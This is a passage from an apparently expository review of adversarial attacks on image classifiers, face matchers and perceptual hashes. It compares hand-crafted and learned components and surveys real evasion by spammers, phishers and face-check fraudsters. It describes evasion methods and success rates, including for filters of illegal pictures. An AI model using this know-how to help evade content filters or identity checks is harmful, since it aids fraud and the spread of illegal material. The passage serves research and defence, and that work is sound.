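The evidence from networks trained on real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into image classifiers and measured how well the overlaps predicted an attack's effect on other classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but that network classified only 58.7 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent and the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient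 for vulnerability but do not claim it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network, so they estimated it indirectly. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's internal numbers from a small set of features. The rebuilt numbers were more accurate for robust networks, which suggests that features overlap less in those networks. In the last stage of an ordinary network, a strong iterated attack raised the number of active features from 126 to 351, but the one-step attack raised it only to 128. They attribute the difference to the iterated attack's greater strength. They conclude that superposition is a major factor and possibly the main one, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

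Older results indicate that superposition cannot be the only cause. The linear digit classifier that failed in the tests of Szegedy and colleagues had 784 inputs and only ten classes, so it had no need to make classes share dimensions. Eigenfaces are orthogonal by construction, so they don't overlap, but an eigenface code is still a weighted sum of pixels. Where superposition does matter, it affects almost only learned components. An engineer who counts holes and free ends has no reason to mix the two counts, and stores them as separate numbers.

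### No specification to check and no rule to edit

People also build, test and repair learned components differently from hand-crafted ones. An engineer can define a hole exactly, as a white region surrounded by black pixels. There are about 33.6 million possible black-and-white pictures of 5 by 5 pixels, and a computer could check a hole counter against the definition on every one. No such definition exists for "a photograph of this employee". The builders of a face matcher have only examples, and they can't test every picture, because even a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 256¹⁰²⁴ possible versions.

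Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, argue that defence is hard partly because a model has to be right on every possible input, but people test it on very few. Goodfellow adds that having people label every attacked image would be slow and expensive. Researchers therefore assume that an image very close to a labelled one has the same label, and they test only within that small distance. He regards this as a game for basic research, not a model of real security.

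Hand-crafted character readers only partly avoid this problem. An engineer can verify the hole counter, but the rule that a shape with one hole and two free ends is an A has no complete specification to check it against, because nobody has defined every shape that people accept as an A.

Gradients help an attacker find adversarial examples, and end-to-end training requires them. Hiding them gives little protection, because the attacker can use a substitute model. The substitute can be a different kind of model, since adversarial examples often transfer between SVMs and decision trees, according to Goodfellow. Attackers also had a useful gradient for SIFT, so this advantage depends more on smooth calculations than on learning.

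Attackers can find a good substitute more easily because many builders start from the same public networks and image collections. Goodfellow cites an experiment by Yanpei Liu and colleagues, who made changes that fooled four ImageNet networks at once and then tried them on a fifth. The fifth network classified between 0 and 6 per cent of the altered images correctly, depending on which network they had left out. The changes were fairly large, typically about 17 brightness levels out of 255.

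Hand-crafted components share code too, and anyone could download GOCR or SIFT. But an attack on one version of SIFT left almost all the keypoints found by another version intact until the attackers included that version in the attack too. Anderson explains that networks can share a weakness without sharing code because their blind spots depend on the training data. He and his colleagues experimented with inserting a secret key into each network to move its blind spots to different places.

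When someone finds a weakness, the owner has to repair it. Google long preferred hand-written rules for search ranking because an engineer could change the rule that caused a bad result. Attackers constantly targeted those rules. According to Anderson, firms that sold higher rankings during the 2000s manipulated every signal they could, for example by hiding text on web pages, and the search engines penalised them. Microsoft's Bing nevertheless adopted machine learning early.

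Editing a rule can have side effects too. An engineer who tells a reader to ignore one-pixel gaps restores the hole in the cut A, but may also turn a C with a narrow opening into an O. The engineer can foresee this by thinking about the rule, whereas after retraining, the only way to find out which other decisions have changed is to test for them. Goodfellow and Papernot compare the process to a game of whack-a-mole. A network trained to resist a one-step attack usually resists it but usually still fails against an iterated one.

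Owners can also work around a weak component. According to Anderson, the makers of at least one car vision system deliberately made it less sensitive, which makes it harder to fool, and relied more on radar and ultrasonic sensors.

### Adversarial training as a test

If learned components are fragile because ordinary training ignores fragility, then changing what training rewards should help. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, is at least able to represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still separates the classes. Adversarial training looks for such a function. Instead of minimising the average loss, it chooses

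θ* = the θ that minimises (1/n) · Σᵢ max over δ of L(F(xᵢ + δ, θ), yᵢ)

where δ is any change within the budget. For every image, the computer first searches for the change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image.

In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, this raised accuracy at a budget of 0.5 from zero to 70.90 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.25 to 90.83 per cent. The gain is evidence against the claim that high dimensions make fragility unavoidable, at least for changes of this size. It also shows that a component learned from examples can be much less fragile than usual.

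The loss of ordinary accuracy is expected if training has to give up fragile but useful features. Andrew Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that the lower figure may be more realistic for a network that is supposed to see as people do. But the loss does not prove the fragile-feature account. The superposition account also predicts it, because a network that has to keep its features further apart can store fewer of them.

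The best networks are still far from secure. The usual test applies AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to CIFAR-10 pictures and allows each colour value to change by up to 8 levels out of 255. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives the state of the art on this test as 70.69 per cent of attacked pictures classified correctly, by a network from 2023, compared with 43.21 per cent for a baseline from 2020. An ordinary network classifies about 95 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. The similarity between 70.69 per cent and the 70.90 per cent of Ilyas and colleagues is a coincidence, since the two tests set different limits on the changes.

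The record may have moved since 2023, but progress on this test looks slow. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares ordinary networks with 98 robust ones from RobustBench, the standard public ranking, and the newest of those date from 2024. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes lower accuracy on unaltered images as a common drawback of adversarial training. The test uses small pictures in ten classes, so its figures do not show how often a face matcher or a document reader would fail. They are also upper limits, because a better attack could lower them.

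Adversarial training can also create a weakness. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues found that a network can give the same answer for completely different images, and that networks trained to ignore small changes seem more prone to this. A matcher that has learned to ignore too much could accept a stranger whose face looks different from the employee's.

Whether the accuracy is worth giving up depends on how often attacks occur. If a share p of all inputs are attacks and all errors are equally costly, the robust network is the better choice when

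p × (its gain under attack) > (1 − p) × (its loss on ordinary inputs)

In Ilyas and colleagues' figures, the gain is 70.90 percentage points and the loss is 4.42, so attacks must make up more than about 5.9 per cent of the inputs for the gain to outweigh the loss. Goodfellow did a similar calculation for a defended ImageNet network and got about 7.1 per cent. He noted that the calculation assumes attackers will be equally active whichever network the owner installs, but a weaker network may attract more attackers.

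## Hand-crafted and learned components under the same attacks, 2017 to 2026

If learned components are fragile because training picks up faint patterns that no engineer would choose, faint changes to a picture should harm them more than they harm hand-crafted components. Since 2017 several groups have tried the same or roughly comparable attacks on both kinds. Almost all the hand-crafted systems they tested were mixed components. The clearest exceptions are two perceptual hashes, PhotoDNA and PDQ.

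The hand-crafted systems were also usually less accurate before any attack, which distorts the comparison. A common correction is to report the loss as a share of the original accuracy:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

This helps only in part. If an attack reduces two components to guessing among ten classes, both end at 10 per cent accuracy. The relative drop is 89 per cent for a component that started at 90 per cent but only 67 per cent for one that started at 30 per cent, although neither has any useful accuracy left.

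### Changes made for a network and tried on HOG

HOG counts edge directions in cells of 8 by 8 pixels, then rescales the counts to cancel differences in lighting. The rescaling makes HOG sensitive to faint edges in plain areas, so a faint change to the pixels can affect its output even though the counts are coarse.

Take a cell with brightness 100 in its left half and 200 in its right half, on a scale of 0 to 255. Only the 16 pixels beside the boundary register a change, each of strength 100, so the cell has a count of 1,600 for left-to-right edges and zero for every other direction. A cell of plain sky, with 100 on the left and 102 on the right, has a count of 32 in the same direction. If HOG rescales each cell on its own, with the constant c set to 1, the counts become

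1,600/√(1,600² + 1²) ≈ 1.000  and  32/√(32² + 1²) ≈ 0.9995

HOG therefore gives the two cells almost the same description. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 3 levels can set the top half of the sky cell to 99 and the bottom half to 103. This moves the whole count from left-to-right edges to top-to-bottom edges, which changes the description as much as possible. The cell with the strong edge is much harder to disturb. Even if the attacker filled it with faint horizontal stripes, the count for top-to-bottom edges would reach only about 0.18.

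Dalal and Triggs rescaled the cells in each 2 by 2 block together, which reduces the problem. When a block also contains the strong edge, the sky cell's count shrinks to 0.02, so repainting that cell makes little difference, but the weakness remains in blocks that are all sky.

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested whether changes made to pictures to fool a neural network also fool classifiers that use HOG. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and altered them to fool VGG16, a convolutional network, using the one-step fast gradient sign method and a ten-step version called projected gradient descent (PGD). In most tests, they changed each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255. They then tried the altered pictures on four standard classifiers and a small neural network, all trained on HOG descriptions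 of the original pictures.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with single-cell blocks, as in the example above. AlexNet was not used to make the changes, so its results show how well they carried over to another network.

| Classifier | New pictures, no attack | Training pictures, no attack | Training pictures, one-step attack | Training pictures, ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
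| HOG + linear SVM | 41.3 | 42.0 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| HOG + decision tree | 23.4 | 35.2 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| HOG + nearest neighbours | 26.9 | 54.3 | 30.4 | 37.0 |
| HOG + kernel SVM (curved boundary) | 33.4 | 74.3 | 31.0 | 43.2 |
| AlexNet | 84 | 90 | about 77 | about 83 |
| VGG16, the network under direct attack | 89 | 98 | about 18 | about 1 |

At this budget, the one-step attack caused relative drops of 16.6 to 59.1 per cent across all the HOG settings, compared with 14.4 per cent for AlexNet. Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-crafted features give no inherent protection against changes designed to fool a network.

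The drops in accuracy are probably inflated, because the researchers measured them on the same pictures they had used to fit the classifiers. The nearest-neighbour classifier copies the majority label of the three most similar training pictures, and an unaltered training picture is always most similar to itself. Under attack, this classifier and the kernel SVM scored about as well as they did on new, unaltered pictures, so much of their drop may only reflect losing the advantage of having seen the pictures before. The linear SVM gives better evidence because it did equally well on new pictures and training pictures, and it still lost 35 per cent of its accuracy under the one-step attack.

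Hsain and colleagues also didn't include a control with random noise of the same size, so it isn't clear how much of the damage required an attack. They didn't repeat their runs either. The small neural network scored 48.5 per cent in one run and 42.0 in another on the same unaltered HOG descriptions, a gap large enough to hide some of the differences between settings. At a stated budget of 8 levels per pixel, the average cosine similarity between original and altered pictures was 0.83. Changes that small should leave it above 0.99 in an ordinary photograph, so either the pictures changed by more than the budget or the figure measures something else.

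The one-step attack did more harm than the ten-step attack in all 32 combinations of standard classifier and setting, and in all eight with the small network. On VGG16 itself, the ten-step attack did more harm. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the extra steps exploit peculiarities of VGG16 that HOG discards, while a single step disturbs the edges that HOG counts. But the one-step attack also did more harm to AlexNet, so the reversal is not specific to HOG. The one-step attack may do more harm because it moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, whereas ten steps can leave many pixels closer to their original values. A noise control would also have helped to test this explanation.

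Larger blocks helped most of the classifiers, as expected from the arithmetic. With blocks of 3 by 3 cells, the kernel SVM kept 69 per cent of its accuracy under the one-step attack, compared with 42 per cent for single cells. The decision tree did not benefit and still lost about half of its accuracy. With single cells and a budget of 8 levels, the kernel SVM's accuracy fell to 13.2 per cent, close to guessing.

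All of these classifiers were learned, so the experiment did not test decision rules written by an engineer. It is evidence that putting HOG in front of a learned classifier does not filter out an attack.

### Searching for pictures with SIFT and with a network

An attack computed on VGG16 also gives HOG an advantage, because it wasn't designed for HOG. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019) made a fairer comparison in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?* They built two image search systems, one using features from a deep network and one using SIFT, and attacked each with methods designed for it.

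Each system received a photograph of a landmark in Oxford or Paris and ranked several thousand pictures by similarity to it. The score, mean average precision, is 100 if all the pictures of that landmark come first, and falls as other pictures move above them. The neural attack used the network's gradient to push the network's description of the query as far as possible from the original. Against SIFT, the researchers tried five methods of removing keypoints or creating false ones, all from the same line of work as the SIFT attacks of 2009 to 2012.

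| Search system | Query | Oxford | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Original | 78.4 | 87.3 |
| Network | Neural attack | 3.9 | 10.5 |
| SIFT | Original | 52.6 | 45.5 |
| SIFT | Best keypoint attack | 41.2 | 29.9 |
| SIFT | Neural attack | 40.9 | 39.2 |

On the Oxford pictures, the network lost 95 per cent of its score and SIFT lost 22 per cent. SIFT's lower starting point cannot explain this difference, because its score under attack was about ten times the network's. Three of the five keypoint methods raised SIFT's score slightly.

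However, the neural attack altered the images more than the keypoint attack did. On a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical, the Oxford queries scored 0.74 after the neural attack and about 0.92 after the keypoint attack, so a keypoint attack that did as much visible damage might have lowered SIFT's score further. The neural attack was also easy to disrupt. Shrinking the altered query to half its size raised the network's score from 3.9 to 55.9, compared with 65.1 for an unaltered query of that size.

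Liu and colleagues included a control with random noise that damaged the pictures about as much as the attack. With whole photographs of Oxford as queries, noise lowered the network's score only from 74.4 to 71.5, while the attack lowered it to 2.3. They also tested two hand-crafted descriptions of a whole picture. For GIST, which summarises the layout of a scene, the attack and the noise both lowered the score from 19.3 to 14.7. For CEDD, which counts colours and textures, noise lowered the score only from 10.8 to 10.7, while the neural attack lowered it to 2.5. So a pattern computed for a network can damage a hand-crafted feature far more than noise does, though it does not always. They did not include this control for SIFT.

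The evidence therefore supports the claim that networks that compute their own features are easier to attack, in the sense that they fail under smaller changes, when an attacker aims faint changes directly at them. It does not show that hand-crafted features generally hold up better when the changes come from another model, because the HOG classifiers lost at least as large a share of their accuracy to those changes as AlexNet did.

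### Photographs and masks in front of a camera

A presentation attack requires only a likeness of the victim, without gradients or queries. In *Deeply Vulnerable*, Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017) compared five face recognition systems on three public datasets of these attacks. The attackers showed cameras printed photographs, or photographs and videos on phone, tablet and monitor screens.

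Three of the systems were deep networks: VGG-Face, LightCNN and an open-source version of FaceNet. The fourth, inter-session variability modelling (ISV), combines hand-crafted and learned parts. It describes small overlapping squares of the face with a fixed mathematical formula, then uses statistics learned from example faces to discount differences between photo sessions. The fifth, ROC-SDK, was a commercial product whose workings were secret.

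The researchers set two thresholds for each system, using separate data. At the balanced threshold, the system wrongly rejects genuine users about as often as it wrongly accepts strangers who claim to be them. At the strict threshold, it accepts one stranger in a thousand. The table shows percentages for all three collections together.

| System | Genuine users rejected, balanced | Attacks accepted, balanced | Genuine users rejected, strict | Attacks accepted, strict |
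|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.5 | 99.9 | 0.5 | 99.8 |
| LightCNN | 1.4 | 99.8 | 1.7 | 99.6 |
| VGG-Face | 2.0 | 97.0 | 3.8 | 92.7 |
| ROC-SDK | 4.8 | 87.8 | 6.7 | 84.5 |
| ISV | 4.7 | 94.4 | 45.0 | 36.1 |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that more accurate face recognition systems are more vulnerable to such attacks. The networks did accept more attacks overall, but ISV's hand-crafted features offered little protection in practice. At the balanced threshold, ISV accepted 95.3 per cent of genuine users and 94.4 per cent of attacks, so it hardly distinguished between them. It accepted far fewer attacks at the strict threshold, but only by also rejecting nearly half of the genuine users. On one collection, it accepted 14.8 per cent of attacks but rejected 50.1 per cent of genuine users, which the researchers consider useless for practical applications. On another, at the strict threshold,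 it accepted 95.0 per cent of attacks, slightly more than VGG-Face did.

ROC-SDK's lower figures are hard to interpret. The software did not process some images, including genuine ones, possibly because it checks image quality first. If so, some of its resistance came from that check rather than from the matcher.

Accurate matchers accept photographs because they tolerate natural variation, such as changes in lighting, focus and camera. A printed photograph differs from a live face in similar ways, with duller colours and less detail, and nobody had trained these networks to tell the two apart. Suppose ordinary variation moves a person's embedding by up to 0.6, a print moves it by 0.3, and the threshold is 1.1. The matcher accepts the print, and a threshold low enough to reject it would often lock out the owner too.

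Tolerance helps the attacker less when the likeness is poor. *Spoofing Deep Face Recognition with Custom Silicone Masks*, a later study by Bhattacharjee, Mohammadi and Marcel, tested the same three networks against masks of six people, made by a special-effects company for about 4,000 dollars each. FaceNet accepted 22.6 per cent of the mask attacks, LightCNN 42.1 per cent and VGG-Face 57.9 per cent. This time the most accurate network was the hardest to fool, probably because a mask is a less faithful copy than a photograph. The percentages are rough because there were only six masks, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. Still, the results show that greater accuracy does not make a matcher more vulnerable to every presentation attack.

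### Perceptual hashes

Perceptual hashes are short codes that online platforms use to recognise known illegal pictures, even after someone has resized or compressed them. Some are hand-crafted throughout, so they can be compared with learned ones. Engineers wrote the formulas for Microsoft's PhotoDNA (2009), which produces 1,152 bits, and Meta's PDQ (2019), which produces 256. Apple's NeuralHash (2021) uses a neural network to produce 96 bits.

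Groups led by Jain, Struppek and Prokos found between 2021 and 2023 that such hashes can be deliberately manipulated. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), by Struppek and colleagues, reports that NeuralHash is vulnerable to evasion and to collisions, in which an unrelated picture gets the hash of a listed one. A collision could put an innocent person under suspicion. The paper calls some of the successful attacks trivial and argues that Apple should not install the system in its existing form.

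In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues tried the same black-box attacks on all three hashes, using 100 photographs and allowing about 5,000 queries for each. An evasion counted as a success if it changed at least 30 per cent of the hash's bits while keeping the visible change to the picture below a fixed limit. They chose 30 per cent because the hashes of most pairs of different pictures differ by at least that much.

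| Hash | How its makers built it | Success rate of the best evasion attack |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Hand-crafted | 92% |
| NeuralHash | Learned | 28% |
| PDQ | Hand-crafted | 1% |

The learned hash ranked between the two hand-crafted ones, so whether a hash is learned does not explain the ranking. The results also depend on how success is defined. If a platform required an exact match, changing one bit of the hash would evade it, and the order might be different.

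More queries can overcome PDQ's resistance. Madden and colleagues cite an earlier attack that succeeded on 73 per cent of pictures with up to eight million queries, about 1,600 times their own limit. They also tried collisions, and failed on all three hashes when they required the code to come within 10 per cent of the target. Earlier researchers had succeeded on 83 per cent of attempts against PhotoDNA and all attempts against PDQ, but they had allowed a difference of up to 30 per cent, more visible changes and far more queries. Madden and colleagues conclude that the three hashes are notably robust, which fits their results for PDQ much better than their result for PhotoDNA.

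In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked eight learned hashes and succeeded on average 98.6 per cent of the time with full knowledge of the hash, but 20.6 per cent without it. The parameters of the first NeuralHash became public, so an attacker could have full knowledge of that version. Microsoft requires users of PhotoDNA to sign non-disclosure agreements, although researchers can test an emulation of it. Neither study gives success rates for attackers with full knowledge of PhotoDNA or PDQ under the same limits, so a white-box comparison between learned and hand-crafted hashes is still missing.

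The evidence is therefore divided on whether learned components take less effort to attack. An attacker with a copy of a learned hash can nearly always evade it, and the network's gradient makes the search quick. But PhotoDNA, which is hand-crafted, was the easiest target of the three for an attacker who could only send queries. Fooling a face matcher with a photograph took the same effort whether its features were hand-crafted or learned, if it had no check for live faces.

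### Places to attack

None of these experiments involved poisoning. NeuralHash can also be attacked through its training data, which PhotoDNA and PDQ don't have. But most systems described as hand-crafted also learn from data, so they differ little from NeuralHash in this respect. The HOG classifiers learned from labelled pictures, and ISV learned from example faces. The SIFT search system of Liu and colleagues sorted its features with a codebook of 20,000 typical patches learned from examples, so someone who could alter those examples might be able to alter the search results.

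Both learned and hand-crafted hashes can also leak information about the pictures they come from. Struppek and colleagues found that NeuralHash codes reveal something about a picture's content, such as the kind of object in it. Madden and colleagues trained networks to rebuild pictures from their hashes. PhotoDNA, which is hand-crafted, was the weakest of the three hashes against this attack. It was the only one from which the networks had some success rebuilding handwritten digits and faces, and the rebuilt faces were not recognisable. PhotoDNA's code is twelve times as long as NeuralHash's, and the researchers think the length matters.

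### Repairs

Defenders can make a learned component harder to attack without retraining it. Sun and colleagues left the eight learned hashes unchanged and added a defence, DualShield, around them. It lowered the average white-box success rate from 98.6 to 11.8 per cent against attackers who knew about it.

DualShield works in two stages. Before a picture is published, the owner makes an invisible change that moves it further from the boundary between match and non-match. When someone later uploads a suspicious picture, the platform compares the two many times, adding fresh random noise to both each time, and goes by the majority. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of the share of comparisons that match, no change to the upload smaller than

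R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can turn the match into a non-match. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, for example, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

Sun and colleagues guarantee a radius of about 0.3 for all eight hashes. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a change of that size moves each value by only a fifth of an 8-bit brightness level. Resistance to larger changes has only been measured in tests, and a better attack could lower it. A photographer can prepare a picture before publishing it, but for illegal pictures already in circulation, only the repeated comparisons are available.

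A simpler defence helped both hand-crafted and learned hashes. Madden and colleagues flipped a tenth of the hash bits at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a change to the picture has helped. The attacks' best success rate fell from 92 to 27 per cent for PhotoDNA and from 28 to 2 per cent for NeuralHash.

Other researchers have used hand-crafted features to protect learned ones. *SIFT-Graph* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) connects each SIFT keypoint in a picture to its nearest neighbours, uses a second network to summarise the resulting graph, and combines the summary with the output of an ordinary image classifier. When the classifier was a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, this lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 97.9 to 96.8 per cent but raised accuracy under PGD, with a budget of about 1.4 levels out of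 255, from 4.1 to 41.1 per cent.

The benefit disappeared quickly as the attack grew stronger. At about 8 levels, the combined system classified 2.8 per cent of the pictures correctly, while the best adversarially trained network reaches about 70 per cent at nearly the same budget in a stricter test. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the plain transformer did slightly better than the combined system at the two smallest budgets.

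Even the gains against small perturbations may not hold against an attacker who knows the system uses SIFT. He and colleagues use random noise to illustrate that keypoints are stable, but the deliberate attacks of 2012 had already removed nearly all keypoints from most test pictures. The 2025 tests include no attack that moves or removes keypoints while also fooling the transformer. The combined system also received training that the plain one did not, which could account for some of the improvement.

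The fix for presentation attacks is a separate check that the face is live. Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a thermal camera costing about 500 dollars, which clearly showed the difference between a silicone mask and skin. This kind of check works alongside any matcher, so the fix is about equally hard for hand-crafted and learned features.

These results do not establish that learned components are harder to repair. None of the studies repaired PhotoDNA or HOG by rewriting its formula, so they did not test the main advantage of hand-written rules, which is that an engineer can edit them. Most of their defences were applied outside the component, and the one that Madden and colleagues tried on both kinds of hash left PhotoDNA much easier to evade than NeuralHash.

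## Attacks for gain on deployed vision systems, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016, researchers, journalists and prosecutors have described people attacking deployed vision systems for money. Advertisers got pornographic pictures past image filters, phishers disguised their copies of login pages, and fraudsters passed face checks in other people's names. These cases can help test the incentive account because they show what the attackers exploited and how much effort they made. Laboratory tests can measure how easily a component fails, but not whether anyone would attack it for money.

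### When an attack pays

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, G the gain if it does, and C the cost of the attempt, including the attacker's time and the risk of punishment. On average, an attempt pays when

p × G > C

Even then, the attacker will choose another method if it brings the same gain for less money. Someone who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds spends C/p on average, so it makes sense to choose the method with the lowest C/p. Suppose an invisible, calculated change to a picture costs 100 dollars in work per attempt and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while blurring the picture costs 1 dollar and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The calculated change costs about 111 dollars per success and the blur costs 10. If a success is worth 200 dollars, both methods are profitable, but the attacker will use the blur.

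A query that a security system flags as bad can cost an attacker more than one it accepts, because the system may then apply further checks to the sender. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramer (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that earlier work measured attacks by their total number of queries. If an accepted query costs 1 cent and a flagged one costs 1 dollar because the attacker loses an account, 10,000 queries cost 5,050 dollars when half are flagged and 100 dollars when none are.

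Large services add other obstacles. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's defence against spam, which one author knew from working at its parent company, Meta. The system checks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and finally examines the content of a post. The image classifiers that researchers usually attack belong mainly to this last stage. The check for automation stops rapid, repeated queries, and blocked spammers usually can't tell which stage blocked them.

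Query counts also leave out labour. In a 2021 competition to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. One person made the 608 queries and finished on day 12. The two-person team that won with 320 made its last submission on day 42, partly because it waited to see how its rivals did. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated them, which may have taken less human effort. These detectors examined a page's code, not its appearance, but any comparison of attacks by query count alone has the same problem.

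Papernot and Goodfellow's *Breaking things is easy* gave the competing explanation in December 2016: failures drew no notice while machine learning was usually wrong. It added that engineers had mostly designed machine learning for a world without opponents. If this explanation applies to crime, we would expect criminals to arrive after the researchers' discoveries and to use them. The incentive account predicts that criminals will use the cheapest method that works, whether or not researchers find it interesting.

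### Advertisements hidden from image filters

Chinese social networks ban pornographic pictures, so advertisers of pornographic websites and apps have a reason to disguise theirs. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about four million pictures from the networks Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo for these disguised advertisements.

Their program, Malèna, first looks for text or a QR code, because an advertisement has to tell viewers where to go. It then locates the people in the picture and examines each one separately, since the advertiser has to leave part of the picture clear enough to attract customers. Finally, it submits the picture to four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and keeps it only if at least one of them misses it. In a test that included 250 genuine cases, Malèna found 212 of them and raised 21 false alarms.

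It found 4,353 disguised advertisements on the two networks. The table shows how their makers altered them. Many pictures combined several changes, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Change | Share of the pictures |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Different colours, such as grey only | 3.7% |
| A texture, such as brick, laid over the picture | 3.0% |
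| Making the picture partly transparent | 1.0% |

All four detectors missed 35.6 per cent of these pictures. That rate is a poor measure of how often a disguise works, because the search left out every picture that all four detectors caught. In a separate test that avoided this problem, Yuan and colleagues distorted 250 undisguised pornographic pictures in five ways and submitted them to Google's and Yahoo's detectors. The distortions made the pictures harder to detect, though some did so only at certain settings. For example, tilting a picture by 45 degrees made it harder to detect, but turning it by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference. The researchers suggest that the detectors' training data did not include tilted pictures. If so, the spammers were exploiting a learned function in a way that anyone could discover by trying.

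Yuan and colleagues also looked for pictures with almost invisible changes that got past all four detectors, and found none. To check that Malèna could have found them, they used a strong gradient-based method to make 200 adversarial examples for Yahoo's network. The network missed all 200, and Malèna caught 196. Yahoo had published this network in 2017, so the spammers could have calculated gradients too, but they apparently preferred effects available in ordinary photo-editing software.

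The spammers did not need a reliable disguise because they could post hundreds of variants of one picture. One campaign, from April to July 2018, used 1,325 pictures and 1,314 accounts to promote at least seven apps, and 1,238 of the pictures were variants of a single image. If each variant had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing a filter, the chance that at least one of 50 would pass is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent. Variants of one picture are not really independent, but a spammer can post many more than 50.

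The spammers also attacked programs that read text. They used hollow, half-transparent or handwritten letters, and replaced words a filter might look for, such as writing "penguin" for the messaging service QQ, whose symbol is a penguin. ZBar, an open-source scanner, could not read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes in the pictures, but the WeChat app could. ZBar uses fixed rules to find a code's standard marks, so the spammers were evading both hand-crafted and learned components in the same pictures.

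### Phishing pages with damaged logos

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or other company to collect passwords. Some detectors examine a picture of the page, for example to check for a known company's logo on a site the company does not own. Apruzzese and colleagues studied one such commercial detector, which combines several image classifiers. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because it could not classify them confidently. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

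The phishers had changed the style of the company's name in 25 of the 100, blurred the logo in 23, cropped the picture in 20, and left out the company's name in 16. Many of these changes make OCR extract the wrong text, as the distortions in image spam had done 16 years earlier. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the phishers were unlikely to have calculated gradients, though they admitted that they could not prove from the pictures how the phishers had designed them.

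The study's sample would also exclude any gradient attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless, because such a page would never reach an analyst. The study is therefore good evidence that simple methods are common, but weaker evidence that nobody uses complicated ones.

When phishers blur or restyle a logo, they exploit the image classifiers, at least some of which are learned. Removing the logo exploits the detector's design instead, because there is nothing left to compare, and a hand-crafted logo matcher using SIFT would have the same problem. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* also reports logo removal, in a much larger collection of 451,000 real phishing sites. It finds that some detectors with high accuracy on curated test sets did much worse on these sites. Attackers mainly interfered with steps in the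 detectors' processing, imitated harmless logos, or used simple tricks such as leaving logos out.

Disguising a phishing page from a detector can reduce what it earns, because people may notice the changes. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed 470 people a mixture of genuine and fake pages. For half of the participants, the fakes were ordinary phishing pages. For the other half, they were pages that had evaded a detector, some made by the researchers and some taken from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected. People recognised the real phishers' evasive pages as fake more often than ordinary phishing pages. Spelling mistakes added by the researchers also made a page easier to recognise as fake, but a new background picture did not. All participants knew that they were looking for fakes, so they were probably more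 alert than a phisher's usual victims.

A phisher may still accept that loss, because a page that deceives 5 per cent of its visitors earns more than one that deceives 8 per cent if it stays online twice as long.

### Face checks on accounts

Face checks protect more valuable things than advertising space. China's tax authority issues official invoices that record payments between businesses, and companies can use false ones to evade tax. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors in Shanghai charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, whose shell company had issued false invoices to clients. The Star (2021) carried the same report on 31 March. The pair had operated since 2018, and the invoices had a total face value of 500 million yuan, or about 76 million dollars. The pair's profit and the state's loss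 are unknown, but both were probably much smaller than that total.

The fraudsters bought photographs and personal data, and used software to make the faces appear to nod and blink. They then fed the face recognition system a prepared video instead of live video from a phone's camera. Specialists call this an injection attack because the false video bypasses the camera, whereas a presentation attack puts something false in front of it.

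As with the laptop logins of 2009, the matcher received an image of the right face, and the fraudsters defeated the check that the person was live. They also exploited the fact that the system accepted whatever the phone sent as coming from its camera. They got the photographs and data they needed through the trade in stolen ones. A hand-crafted matcher would not have helped. One based on Kanade's 16 measurements, for instance, would also have matched an accurate picture of the right face.

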